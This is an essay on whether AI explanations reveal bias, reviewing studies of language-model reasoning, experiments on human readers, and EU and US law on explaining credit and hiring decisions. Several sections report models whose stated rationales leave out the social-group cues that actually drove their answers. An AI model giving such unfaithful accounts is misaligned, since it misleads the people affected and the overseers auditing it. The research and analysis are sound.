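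GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, the model often chose the man asking for help, though the question was no less ambiguous. They suggest that safety training had taught the model to avoid judging people when a question mentions their social group, and that its explanations left this out.

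On 30 questions about social groups, GPT-3.5's explanations had the highest average score for faithfulness, 0.75, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The ranking is uncertain because there were so few questions. Despite their higher score, GPT-3.5's explanations hid the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes did not make their explanations more faithful, and sometimes made them less so.

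### Cues that models admit to using

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied models that interpret images as well as text. They distinguish two ways a model's reasoning can fail to disclose a bias. The model can rationalise the biased answer with a coherent argument, or it can reason inconsistently, arguing for one answer and then giving another. For example, one model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer.

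Inconsistent reasoning is easier to catch because the contradiction is visible in the text, even if the model never mentions the bias. Such reasoning was common when the researchers added a misleading written hint to a question about which of two objects was closer, but much less common when the misleading cue was in the image.

They also used two collections of photographs in which a misleading cue occurs naturally. In one, models classified birds as water birds or land birds, and the background could mislead them. In the other, models classified celebrities as blond or not, and the person's sex could mislead them because more of the blond celebrities were women. When the background had apparently swayed the answer, the 12 models gave it as a reason between 41% and 94% of the time. When sex had apparently swayed the answer, eleven models never gave it as a reason, and the twelfth did so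 1% of the time. Many mentioned the person's sex, but not as a reason.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reported using the background 70% of the time and the person's sex never, although the two had effects of similar size. It was 7 points more accurate on birds when the background pointed to the right answer, and 5 points more accurate on hair colour when the person's sex did. This counts against the explanation that the background was harder to overlook because it had a bigger effect. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models cite a cue when it seems reasonable to rely on it. A lake is some evidence that a bird is a water bird, but nobody should need to know a person's sex to see their hair colour. The researchers have not tested this directly, but it also fits how models treated good English in hiring and lending.

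If the idea is right, explanations are least informative about the biases people most want to find, since a model is unlikely to state a reason that would be unacceptable in a refusal letter. Looking for inconsistencies offers little help, because they were rare in both photograph tests. A reader would usually have seen a coherent argument about the colour of someone's hair.

### Better explanations for some groups

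Even when two people get the same decision, the quality of the explanation may depend on their demographic group. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models each decision and asked them only to explain it. The 80 scenarios covered hiring, credit, medicine and law, and each had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic details, usually signalled by a name.

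The main result is that the explanations differed significantly on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading difficulty. But the tests used the size of each difference and ignored its direction, so almost any two texts would count as different. Veldanda did not compare explanations for two people from the same group, which would have shown how much difference to expect from a change of name alone.

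The comparisons that take direction into account are more useful. Four of the 25 were statistically significant, when about one would be expected by chance. Women's explanations were 17 words longer on average than men's and gave more reasons. Explanations for Muslims gave fewer reasons than those for Christians and were harder to read. The religious comparison rests on only eight scenarios, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, it would matter to someone like Karim even when the decision is fair, because a letter with fewer reasons gives her less to check. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations, did not significantly reduce the differences in length, tone or reading difficulty.

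### Why other tests find little sign of hidden bias

Some evidence suggests that protected attributes are not the main source of misleading explanations. Matton and colleagues also tested models on 30 medical exam questions. The two GPT models' explanations rarely cited the patients' demographic details, which was accurate because those details had little effect on their answers. The misleading claims concerned clinical evidence. For one patient, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer. The model's explanations never mentioned it but nearly always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect.

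Mayne and colleagues found that changing a person's sex, race or age hardly affected the risk of a seriously misleading explanation. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) reports that a model acting as a recruiter gave very little weight to gender and ethnicity on average, but its scoring still varied with them.

These findings are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues, because the tests count different things. Suppose a model decides 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in education and 1,000 that differ only in race. Education changes 300 decisions. The rationales always mention it, but so vaguely that an observer mispredicts 60 of the 300. Race changes 30 decisions, the rationales never mention it, and the observer mispredicts all 30. Education accounts for twice as many misleading rationales as race, even though the rationales mislead the observer in only 20%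 of the decisions that education changes, compared with all of those that race changes.

Education is the factor to start with when improving a model's explanations in general. Investigating a suspected racial bias requires knowing how often the model cites race in decisions that race changed, which Arcuschin and colleagues measured. They reported only the factors that models seldom cited, so their low citation rates do not describe every case in which race or sex mattered.

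The tasks also differ in whether sex is an acceptable reason. In Mayne and colleagues' income task, an explanation could cite a person's sex without implying discrimination, because men earn more than women on average. But the law forbids refusing someone a loan because of their sex. If models' explanations mainly cite factors that seem reasonable to use, accurate explanations of income predictions are weak evidence that the same models would disclose the effect of sex on a loan decision.

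## Whether people who read an explanation notice the bias

A faithful explanation exposes bias only if its readers notice the bias. In an earlier example, biased lenders mentioned religion in 80% of their letters, and a letter that didn't mention it lowered the probability of bias from 10% to 2.2%. Suppose a compliance officer at Nadia Karim's bank reads the letters and overlooks half of the mentions. If the officer doesn't object to a letter, the probability of bias falls only to 6.3%. Measuring how much real readers overlook requires experiments on people.

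### What readers are supposed to gain

Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, sorted claims from 175 articles about how explanations benefit fairness into seven types. One is the general claim that explanations help achieve fairness, with no indication of what kind or for whom. Three concern mathematical measures of fairness, such as equal approval rates. Explanations are supposed to help people report these measures, trace them to their sources or improve them. The other three concern people's own views. Explanations are supposed to inform their judgement of whether a system is fair, make the system seem fairer to them, and help them apply their own idea of fairness to its decisions.

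An explanation of a biased system can't both inform people's judgement and make the system seem fairer. Deck and colleagues think explanations should lead people to view a system favourably only when it is fair. But the company that supplies the explanation may want a favourable view either way. Deck and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by John-Mathews, which showed that providers have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to reveal an unfair decision, because it attracts less negative feedback.

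They also cite evidence that people tend to call an unfavourable decision unfair whatever explanation comes with it. A low fairness rating is therefore weak evidence that a reader has noticed a bias. Asking readers what is wrong with the model, or checking whether they rate a biased model lower than a less biased one, gives better evidence.

### Accurate but irrelevant detail

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built an untrustworthy model to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass.

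The study used records of about 20,000 people who took the exam in the 1990s. The model was right 93.7% of the time, but nearly everyone passed, so a model that passed everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time. The 1.1-point difference means that the model wrongly failed about 220 more Black men than it rightly failed.

Each of 83 participants judged whether each of eight candidates would pass. All of them saw the candidate's profile, including race and gender, along with the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. One group saw only this information. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw those statistics, charts comparing the candidate's details with other people's, and short profiles of three similar candidates. Everything on the screen was accurate, but nothing indicated that the model used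 only race and gender.

Participants who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They had followed the model in 89.3% of the cases where they misjudged a candidate, compared with 75.3% for the others. They also reported more trust in the model than the group with the least information.

In that barest condition, 12 of the 28 participants raised a problem with race or gender when they wrote about the model. Fewer did in the other two groups. Only three people in the whole experiment partly identified what the model was using, and nobody identified the full rule. One participant wrote that the model "has no racial or gender bias".

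The results for fairness ratings are weaker than those for agreement. The three groups did not differ significantly on whether the model was ethical, biased in general or fair to both genders. They differed only on racial fairness, which the group with the least information rated 3.9 out of 7 and the other two rated 4.8. The second group saw only accuracy statistics beyond what the first group saw, so a few impressive accuracy figures may be enough to make a model look fairer to Black candidates.

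The experiment tested the effect of irrelevant detail, not of faithful explanation. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out any measure of which inputs mattered. A chart that gave all the weight to race and gender might have alerted nearly everyone to the bias. They also had no fair model for comparison, so the extra detail may have raised people's opinion of any model without making them worse at telling a biased one from a fair one. But a company can easily produce this kind of explanation without saying anything false, and a regulator who checked only its accuracy would find no fault.

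### Clinicians and heatmaps

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested readers who could see that something was wrong with the model. In a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, they asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible for each patient's acute respiratory failure.

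The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without help, then six more with a model's predictions. The predictions for three of those six came from a reasonably accurate model, and the rest came from deliberately biased ones. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured layer over the chest X-ray that marked the areas the model had relied on most.

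| Help given | Accuracy | Change from no help (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The biased models did much more harm than the standard model did good, and the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost points. That improvement was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points), so the heatmaps may have helped substantially or not at all.

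According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for the model that used age highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. To see a problem, a clinician only had to recognize that bones are a poor place to look for pneumonia, even without knowing that they reveal age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice and disregard the predictions, and that "this was surprisingly not the case".

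The study was a web survey, and its participants were younger than average, so experienced clinicians treating a real patient might be more careful. Still, the participants were trained, and they were looking at the kind of image they use at work. The result is a serious problem for American drug regulators, who ask developers in their guidance to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it.

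### When the explanation names race

Readers are more likely to notice bias when the explanation states it in words. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed 160 people predictions of whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The model was trained on data known to be biased against Black defendants, but for half of the participants, the researchers first processed the data to reduce that bias.

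Each participant judged six cases with one of four kinds of explanation. The first listed how much weight the model gave each input, the second gave reoffending rates for groups in the training data, and the third described what had happened to defendants with the same or similar details. The fourth was a counterfactual, for example that the model would have predicted no further offence for a defendant called Nolan if he had been white.

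Participants rated predictions as less fair when changing the defendant's race would have reversed them. Counterfactuals and comparisons with similar defendants made this difference in ratings clearer than the two general descriptions of the model or its data did. A list of weights shows that race counts a little in every case, but readers have to work out for themselves whether it decided a particular case.

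The counterfactual lowered fairness ratings only among participants who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third considered it fair or were neutral, and they did not rate the more biased model lower. The researchers asked for a fairness rating, so these participants may have noticed the effect of race but not objected to it. The effect specific to counterfactuals became statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for these prior views, so the finding needs to be replicated.

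The experiment made detection easier than it would be in practice. Changing race reversed the original model's prediction for only 23 of about 1,000 defendants, but the researchers drew two of each participant's six cases from this group. Someone who read six randomly chosen explanations would have about a 13% chance of seeing at least one such case. An auditor who wants readers to find this kind of bias should therefore select borderline cases for them.

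### Noticing a bias and acting on it

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, with help from a model biased against women. For some participants the model used the applicant's gender, a protected attribute, and for the others it used a proxy, the applicant's university. Some of the universities were women's colleges. The researchers measured both what participants noticed and what they then decided.

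Participants judged ten applicants, five women and five men. The model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time, so its approval rate for women was 67% of its rate for men. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had contributed to the prediction. The researchers then told everyone that the model was biased. Some participants had seen the applicants' universities, and the researchers told some of this group which universities were associated with women. They then gave everyone ten more applicants to judge.

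The chart helped people recognise the bias when it listed gender, but had no significant effect on recognition when it listed a university. In both cases, participants who saw the chart approved fewer women than those who did not, so the chart made their own decisions less fair even when it helped them see the model's bias.

The two effects may have occurred in different people, so they need not contradict each other. Participants who mentioned gender when explaining a decision about a woman tended to stay neutral or predict that she would repay. Others took the chart as information about the applicant. Some who saw a women's college with a negative score wrote that the applicant had not gone to a good college, although nothing else suggested that the college was bad. The researchers also counted a neutral answer as agreement with the model, so some of the apparent agreement was probably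 hesitation.

The charts also made participants more accurate. Goyal and colleagues had added gender to real loan records so that women repaid on time less often, which meant that anyone who followed the model's bias was right more often. A bank that checked only its staff's accuracy would have concluded that the explanations were working well.

Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on bidding for rental housing, by Xinru Wang, Chen Liang and Ming Yin, that found a similar effect. Explanations led people to make less fair decisions, and the effect continued after participants stopped seeing the model's predictions and explanations.

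### Telling readers about the proxy

A chart that shows "Bryn Mawr College" can reveal a bias against women only to people who know that it is a women's college. One participant in Goyal and colleagues' experiment thought it might be one, but did not know how to find discrimination in the charts. When people had no chart, telling them only that the model was biased did not significantly change their views or decisions. When the researchers also told them which colleges were associated with women, more of them recognised the unfairness, but their decisions did not become significantly fairer.

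Participants who had the chart as well as this information recognised the bias more often and approved more women than before, though their accuracy fell by about one percentage point. This is plausibly because the chart showed them which individual predictions the college had lowered, so they knew which ones to question. Not everyone questioned them, and one participant wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

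The improvement mostly reversed harm that the chart had caused. Goyal and colleagues found that people given both the chart and the disclosures recognised bias better than people given neither, but did not make significantly fairer decisions. In the before-and-after comparison, everyone received some disclosure and answered questions about fairness before seeing the second set of applicants, so some of the change may have come from those questions or from practice.

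A more recent study of parole decisions is more favourable. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) concludes that "fairness explanations" helped people working with a program make fairer decisions.

Karim's bank should accompany a chart listing her postcode with a note that the postcode correlates with religion. It should also tell the compliance officer what to do with that knowledge, such as sending the case to someone who will assess it without the model's recommendation.

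### Rationales and comparisons

The readers in these experiments saw charts, heatmaps or sentences built from a template. A rationale written by a language model is harder to check, because it often contains no sign of the bias. The hidden biases in the tests by Arcuschin and colleagues were by definition ones that the models seldom cited, so even a careful reader would usually find no mention of them.

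Looking for a biased tone or a stereotype in the reasoning is not a reliable way to tell whether an answer is biased. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and answers of five language models. In most cases the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was below 0.6, so the first accounted for less than 36% of the variation in the second. Even a reader who judged the reasoning perfectly would often be wrong about whether the answer was biased.

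Comparing cases may do more to help readers notice bias. Claude Sonnet 4's rationales for the white janitor and the Black janitor each sound sensible alone, but anyone who read both would ask why the same income counted for one man and against the other.

This is a reasonable expectation, not an experimental result. Goyal and colleagues showed participants one applicant at a time, which they list as a limitation of their study. Even so, one participant overruled the model after remembering a man with the same occupation as the woman it had marked down. Correll and colleagues also showed their eight candidates one after another, and no one worked out the rule even after seeing all eight.

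The choice of cases probably matters as much as the number. Correll and colleagues' fullest explanation included three similar candidates, but it gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail. For Karim, it would be useful to compare her refusal with the model's decision on a copy of her application that described her as treasurer of a church. If the model approved the copy, the compliance officer could see without the rationales that the change had mattered, but she could use them to find which of Karim's finances the model had described differently.

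## What one person's explanation can prove in law

The compliance officer at Nadia Karim's bank can run an altered copy of her application through the model and see what changes, but Karim has only her own letter and any fuller explanation the law lets her demand. European and American law both give refused borrowers some right to an explanation, but only of their own case.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

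An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to give a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. It relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's ability to pay. Yet CK's credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

An Austrian court found that the company had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, by failing to give CK "meaningful information about the logic involved". Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* reports that her attempt to enforce the ruling failed, on the ground that the company had already told her enough. The Vienna Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to disclose.

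The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that CK was entitled to an "explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (judgment quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray). According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.

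The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful, not just plausible, but a customer cannot tell whether it is faithful by reading it.

The Court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The company would normally choose which change to describe in this kind of counterfactual explanation, so a European bank could tell someone in Karim's position about her income and leave out the mosque. The suggestion also covers only data that the company took into account, so a bank that holds her postcode but not her religion could not test how changing her religion would affect the result.

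She might still learn something useful from the bank's list of the data it used. If the list includes her membership of religious organisations, she has a reason to investigate further, and if it gives a wrong figure for her debt payments, she has found a mistake.

Dun & Bradstreet could not withhold the information just by calling it a trade secret. The Court held that a company must give any information it considers secret, or that includes other people's data, to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National laws may not set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved. An authority with access to the model could help uncover bias by running the paired tests that CK cannot. However, its task in such a dispute is to decide what to disclose, so it may have no reason to look for discrimination.

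### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right that CK used applies to decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score counts as such a decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on it. The right may not cover decisions by a loan officer who reviews each case properly but is still influenced by a program's recommendation.

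Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further, letting people demand a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for credit scoring and hiring. The decision must also have legal or similarly serious effects on the person, and they must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

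Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) argue in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, that the duty to explain under Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers any use of a high-risk system that could substantially influence the result, even if a person makes the final choice. They also argue that a bank cannot avoid the duty by claiming that it used such a system only for minor preparatory work.

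If Karim learned what role the system played, she could decide whether to investigate the program or the loan officer, but she still would not know how either treated Christians. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the main duties for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, to 2 December 2027. Those duties are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which kept the general start date, and the amending regulation does not change the article's wording. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that this date still stands. On this reading, Article 86 has applied for four months.

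But a bank could dispute that reading, because Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems and the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, so it is already clear which systems it covers.

The bank's better argument comes from the amended Article 111(2), which applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems in use before Chapter III's start date "only if" their design changes significantly on or after that date. Operators include the banks and employers that use the systems. If the start date is 2 December 2027, the exemption covers nearly every private user of such a system today, since no system can yet have changed after that date.

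A claimant could answer that the regulation's preamble explains this exemption in terms of certification and design requirements, which have little to do with explaining a decision to a customer. The phrase "date of application of Chapter III" is also unclear, because other parts of the chapter already apply. The official text supports both sides. Until a court rules, a person refused credit in late 2026 should not rely on Article 86 alone.

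### Notices to refused borrowers

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, gives European borrowers stronger rights. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, though not mortgages, and required EU countries to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. When a lender assesses a borrower using automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. They can also give their own view and have the lender review the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, these rights apply even if the decision is not fully automated.

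The directive also forbids lenders to assess borrowers using data about religion, ethnic origin or health. If a lender had counted the mosque against Karim, it could explain its decision faithfully only by admitting that it had broken the law, and few lenders would knowingly admit that.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons, and according to its official commentary, listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must disclose the actual reasons even if the applicant would not see how they relate to repaying a loan, but it does not have to explain how or why each one counted. The regulation's sample form includes "excessive obligations in relation to income", which is almost exactly what Karim's bank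 wrote.

The commentary describes ways for lenders that use scoring systems to select the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average and list the factors with the largest shortfalls. In the earlier scoring example, Karim would have got the loan without the deduction for the line about the mosque, but that deduction was only the third largest, after those for her debts and income. A notice would have to list at least three reasons to reveal it.

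This duty still applied in late 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the rules, withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but Congress imposed the duty, so the Bureau cannot remove it.

### An error somewhere nearby

Suppose a bank complies with all these rules but its explanation looks absurd, showing, say, that asking for more money would have helped. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) work out what an applicant can prove from such an explanation in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*.

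They start from the bank's own policy, which is to approve anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds some threshold, τ. Three things can then come apart:

- *y*, whether the applicant would in fact repay, which nobody knows in advance;
- *p*(*x*) > τ, the decision that her true details justify;
- *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, the decision that the model makes from the details on file.

They use these to define four levels of contestability, listed here from the strongest ground for complaint to the weakest.

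| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about her, for example because she would repay | Relevant facts that the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true details justify a different decision | Wrong data on file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about someone like her | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
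| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone like her | LIME weights that conflict with a sound intuition |

An anchor is a rule that is enough to determine the model's decision in similar cases, such as "refuse anyone with this account status who wants a loan of more than 31 months". The intuitions are the rules of thumb Selbst and Barocas expect people to use when judging explanations, such as that similar applicants should get the same decision and that a higher income should not hurt an applicant's chances.

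Freiesleben and colleagues' main result is that even when these intuitions are correct, the explanations reach only the two lower levels, neither of which is enough to reverse a decision.

In their loan example, a model trained on German credit records refused an applicant whose requested amount was recorded as 1,344, but would have approved the same person at 1,382. LIME also indicated that a larger request helped. The two applications are almost identical and ought to get the same decision, so the model must be wrong about at least one of them. But the mistake may be approving the larger request, in which case the refusal was correct.

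This can happen in a slightly adapted version of their mathematical counterexample. Suppose the bank approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, and its model doubles every low probability. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40%, and the model refuses her. Someone with a true chance of 26% gets 52%, and the model approves him. By comparing the two, the refused applicant can prove that the model made a mistake, but the mistake was approving the other person, so it gives her no claim to a loan.

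The German model was poor. It was right 68% of the time, while calling everyone a good risk would have been right about 70% of the time. A bank's model would probably produce fewer such oddities, but the logic does not depend on the model's quality. An applicant who finds an oddity has a reason to ask for a closer look, though Freiesleben and colleagues consider it a weak signal because most models make errors somewhere.

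### Evidence that justifies reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think should lead a bank to change its mind.

One is disagreement among models that are equally well supported. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random starting point. Suppose Karim's bank trained 100 models in the same way, all about equally accurate, and 35 of them approved her while 65 refused. If she is a good risk, 65 models are wrong about her, and if she is a bad risk, 35 are. The chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her is therefore at least

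θ = min(share that approve, share that refuse) = 35%.

She has a better argument that the refusal was arbitrary than that it was wrong. The bank has no good reason to prefer a model that refused her to an equally good one that didn't. But she can't conclude that the refusal is at least 35% likely to be wrong, because the models that would have approved her may be the mistaken ones.

Wrong data on file is a much clearer ground. If Karim pays $1,250 a month towards her debts and the bank recorded $1,520, her true debt ratio is about 31%, not 38%. If the model approves her at 31%, the bank can defend the refusal only by rejecting its own model. To make this argument, she must be able to see the data and test the corrected figure.

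The remaining kind is a relevant fact that the model didn't use. A student flagged for cheating by a program might produce earlier drafts of the essay, and Karim might show that one of her debts ends next month. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that giving an ideal model more information does not increase its mistakes on average. Their proof applies to a threshold of 50%. With a stricter threshold, extra information can increase the number of mistakes, though it should still reduce their overall cost to the bank.

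They think the GDPR arguably already gives people access to all three. The CK judgment supports them on the data used and, to some extent, on the effect of changing it, but it falls far short of requiring a bank to train 100 models and report how often their results differ.

None of this evidence is designed to reveal discrimination. A model could have the right data, agree with every alternative model and predict repayment accurately, and still count religion against Karim. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this. They deliberately set aside ethical grounds for complaint and note that using a protected attribute can be discriminatory even when it helps predict an outcome.

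### When a counterfactual names the attribute

A counterfactual about religion avoids the problem in the German loan example. Suppose the bank would have approved Karim if she had been treasurer of a church. That is direct evidence for her complaint that the bank treated her differently because of religion, and she does not have to show which of the two decisions misjudged the risk.

Huang and Grote defend this use of counterfactuals. They think "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" could be enough on its own to contest a rejection, even if some smaller change would also have altered the result. In their example, an employer would have hired an applicant called Kenji if he had had one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. The employer might prefer to tell him only about the experience, but Huang and Grote think he should be able to rely on the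 counterfactual about race.

They require weaker evidence than Freiesleben and colleagues do. They accept evidence that shows a serious possibility of error and so should trigger a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing the decision.

Discrimination is harder to prove when it works through a proxy. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was at the centre of an American discrimination dispute over personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The counterfactual "If you had scored better on the test, you would have got an interview" was essential to his case, but it proved only part of it. He also had to show that his illness lowered his score and had little bearing on how well he could do the job. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support him, but another applicant with the same score and explanation might have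 had none.

Huang and Grote concede that a company can give a refused applicant whichever true counterfactual suits the company best. They call this "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. An applicant also needs more counterfactuals to rule out discrimination on combinations of attributes. Three attributes have seven combinations to check, and ten have 1,023. Huang and Grote therefore think that counterfactuals alone are unlikely to be enough. Besides letting people query the model, they propose case workers who know which questions are worth asking. They leave open how much expense this would justify.

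The two papers reach different conclusions about counterfactuals, but both support letting applicants test the model with inputs they choose. These tests are more useful for showing discrimination than any explanation the company selects.

### The comparison that a claimant lacks

Without such access, a claimant usually has an explanation like this one, which Joseph Mensah might get from the parcel company: "With five years' experience managing staff, you would have had an interview." That statement is true whether the company applies its rule to everyone or waives it for white applicants, so it does not change the probability of bias. Mensah could tell which the company does only by learning how it treated white applicants with similar experience.

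Under EU employment law, someone in Mensah's position has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it. Those facts are difficult to get. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), a German company had twice rejected a software developer of Russian origin, and she wanted to know whether it had hired someone else and on what basis. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to this information, but that a refusal to disclose anything at all could count in her favour.

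A right to an explanation could therefore inadvertently weaken rejected applicants' claims. An employer that sends each of them a bland but accurate paragraph is no longer refusing all information, so a court may have less reason to draw an inference from what it still withholds.

An explanation can supply the missing comparison if it mentions the protected attribute or an obvious proxy, such as the mosque. Otherwise the comparison has to come from other people's cases. In American pretext cases, claimants seek it through court orders for the employer's records, although these orders can be limited, as the Workday applicants have found. In Europe, applicants, including some whom the company accepted, could request their own explanations and pool them. Twenty letters showing that a bank accepted a 38% debt ratio from Christians but not from Muslims would be far stronger evidence than any one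 of them.

Public bodies that enforce discrimination law can also ask for documents on a claimant's behalf. The EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, lets them go through the authority that supervises AI systems to request the documentation that companies keep under the Act. For hiring and credit scoring, however, most duties to create that documentation do not begin until December 2027.

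## Whether explanations can be made more faithful

If Nadia Karim's bank scored loan applications with a short table of points, it could print the table on the back of every refusal letter. Karim would then know how the bank treats a debt ratio of 38% for any applicant, without collecting other people's letters.

### A rule short enough to print

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can understand directly, instead of attaching explanations to complicated ones. A separate explanation that matched the complicated model in every case could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases.

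A wrong explanation can also lead people to accuse a model falsely. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple imitation of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Because the imitation used race, they concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

Rudin's alternative is a scoring table for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It gives up to two points for the number of previous arrests, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being aged 18 to 24, and it subtracts one for being 40 or over. The published risks run from 11.9% for a score of −1 to 95.3% for a score of 4, and they fit the formula

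risk = 1 / (1 + *e*^(1 − score)).

An algorithm chose the items and the points. Algorithms of this kind look for the model that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of items,

where λ is the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds an item only if that corrects at least one more case in 100.

A lender's version might look like this invented one, with approval at 4 points:

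| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Debt payments below 36% of income | 2 |
| Three years in the same job | 1 |
| No missed payment in two years | 1 |
| Savings account that pays interest | 1 |

Karim can score at most 3, so her debts alone are enough to explain the refusal. She can also work out that cutting her payments from $1,520 to just under $1,440 a month would earn her two more points. If the bank really uses only this table, the line about the mosque had no effect.

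But some Muslims avoid interest for religious reasons. Suppose 1,000 Christians and 1,000 Muslims apply, and in each group 400 people score 4 on the other three items and 300 score 3. If 70% of the Christians and 30% of the Muslims have a savings account that pays interest, whatever their other scores, the bank approves 610 Christians and 490 Muslims. Every applicant can read the item that causes the gap, but only someone who knows that some Muslims avoid interest would suspect it.

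Rudin acknowledges that age and criminal history correlate with race in all the datasets her group has used, so her own table could have the same problem. She claims only that people can detect and debate bias more easily in a readable model. This is reasonable, since anyone with the bank's records could delete the savings item and count the approvals again. Readers can also see without an explanation tool that another of her example rules uses sex, because it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, but for a woman of that age only if she has more than three previous offences.

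A short table also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If staff enter 1% of items wrongly, a form with 130 items has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with about 4% for a form with four.

### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Babic and Cohen's made-up law school data suggested that simpler models are less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that this is generally true, at least for data arranged in meaningful columns such as income and debts. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods they tried differed in performance by at most 1%. They gained more by reading the results and correcting the data.

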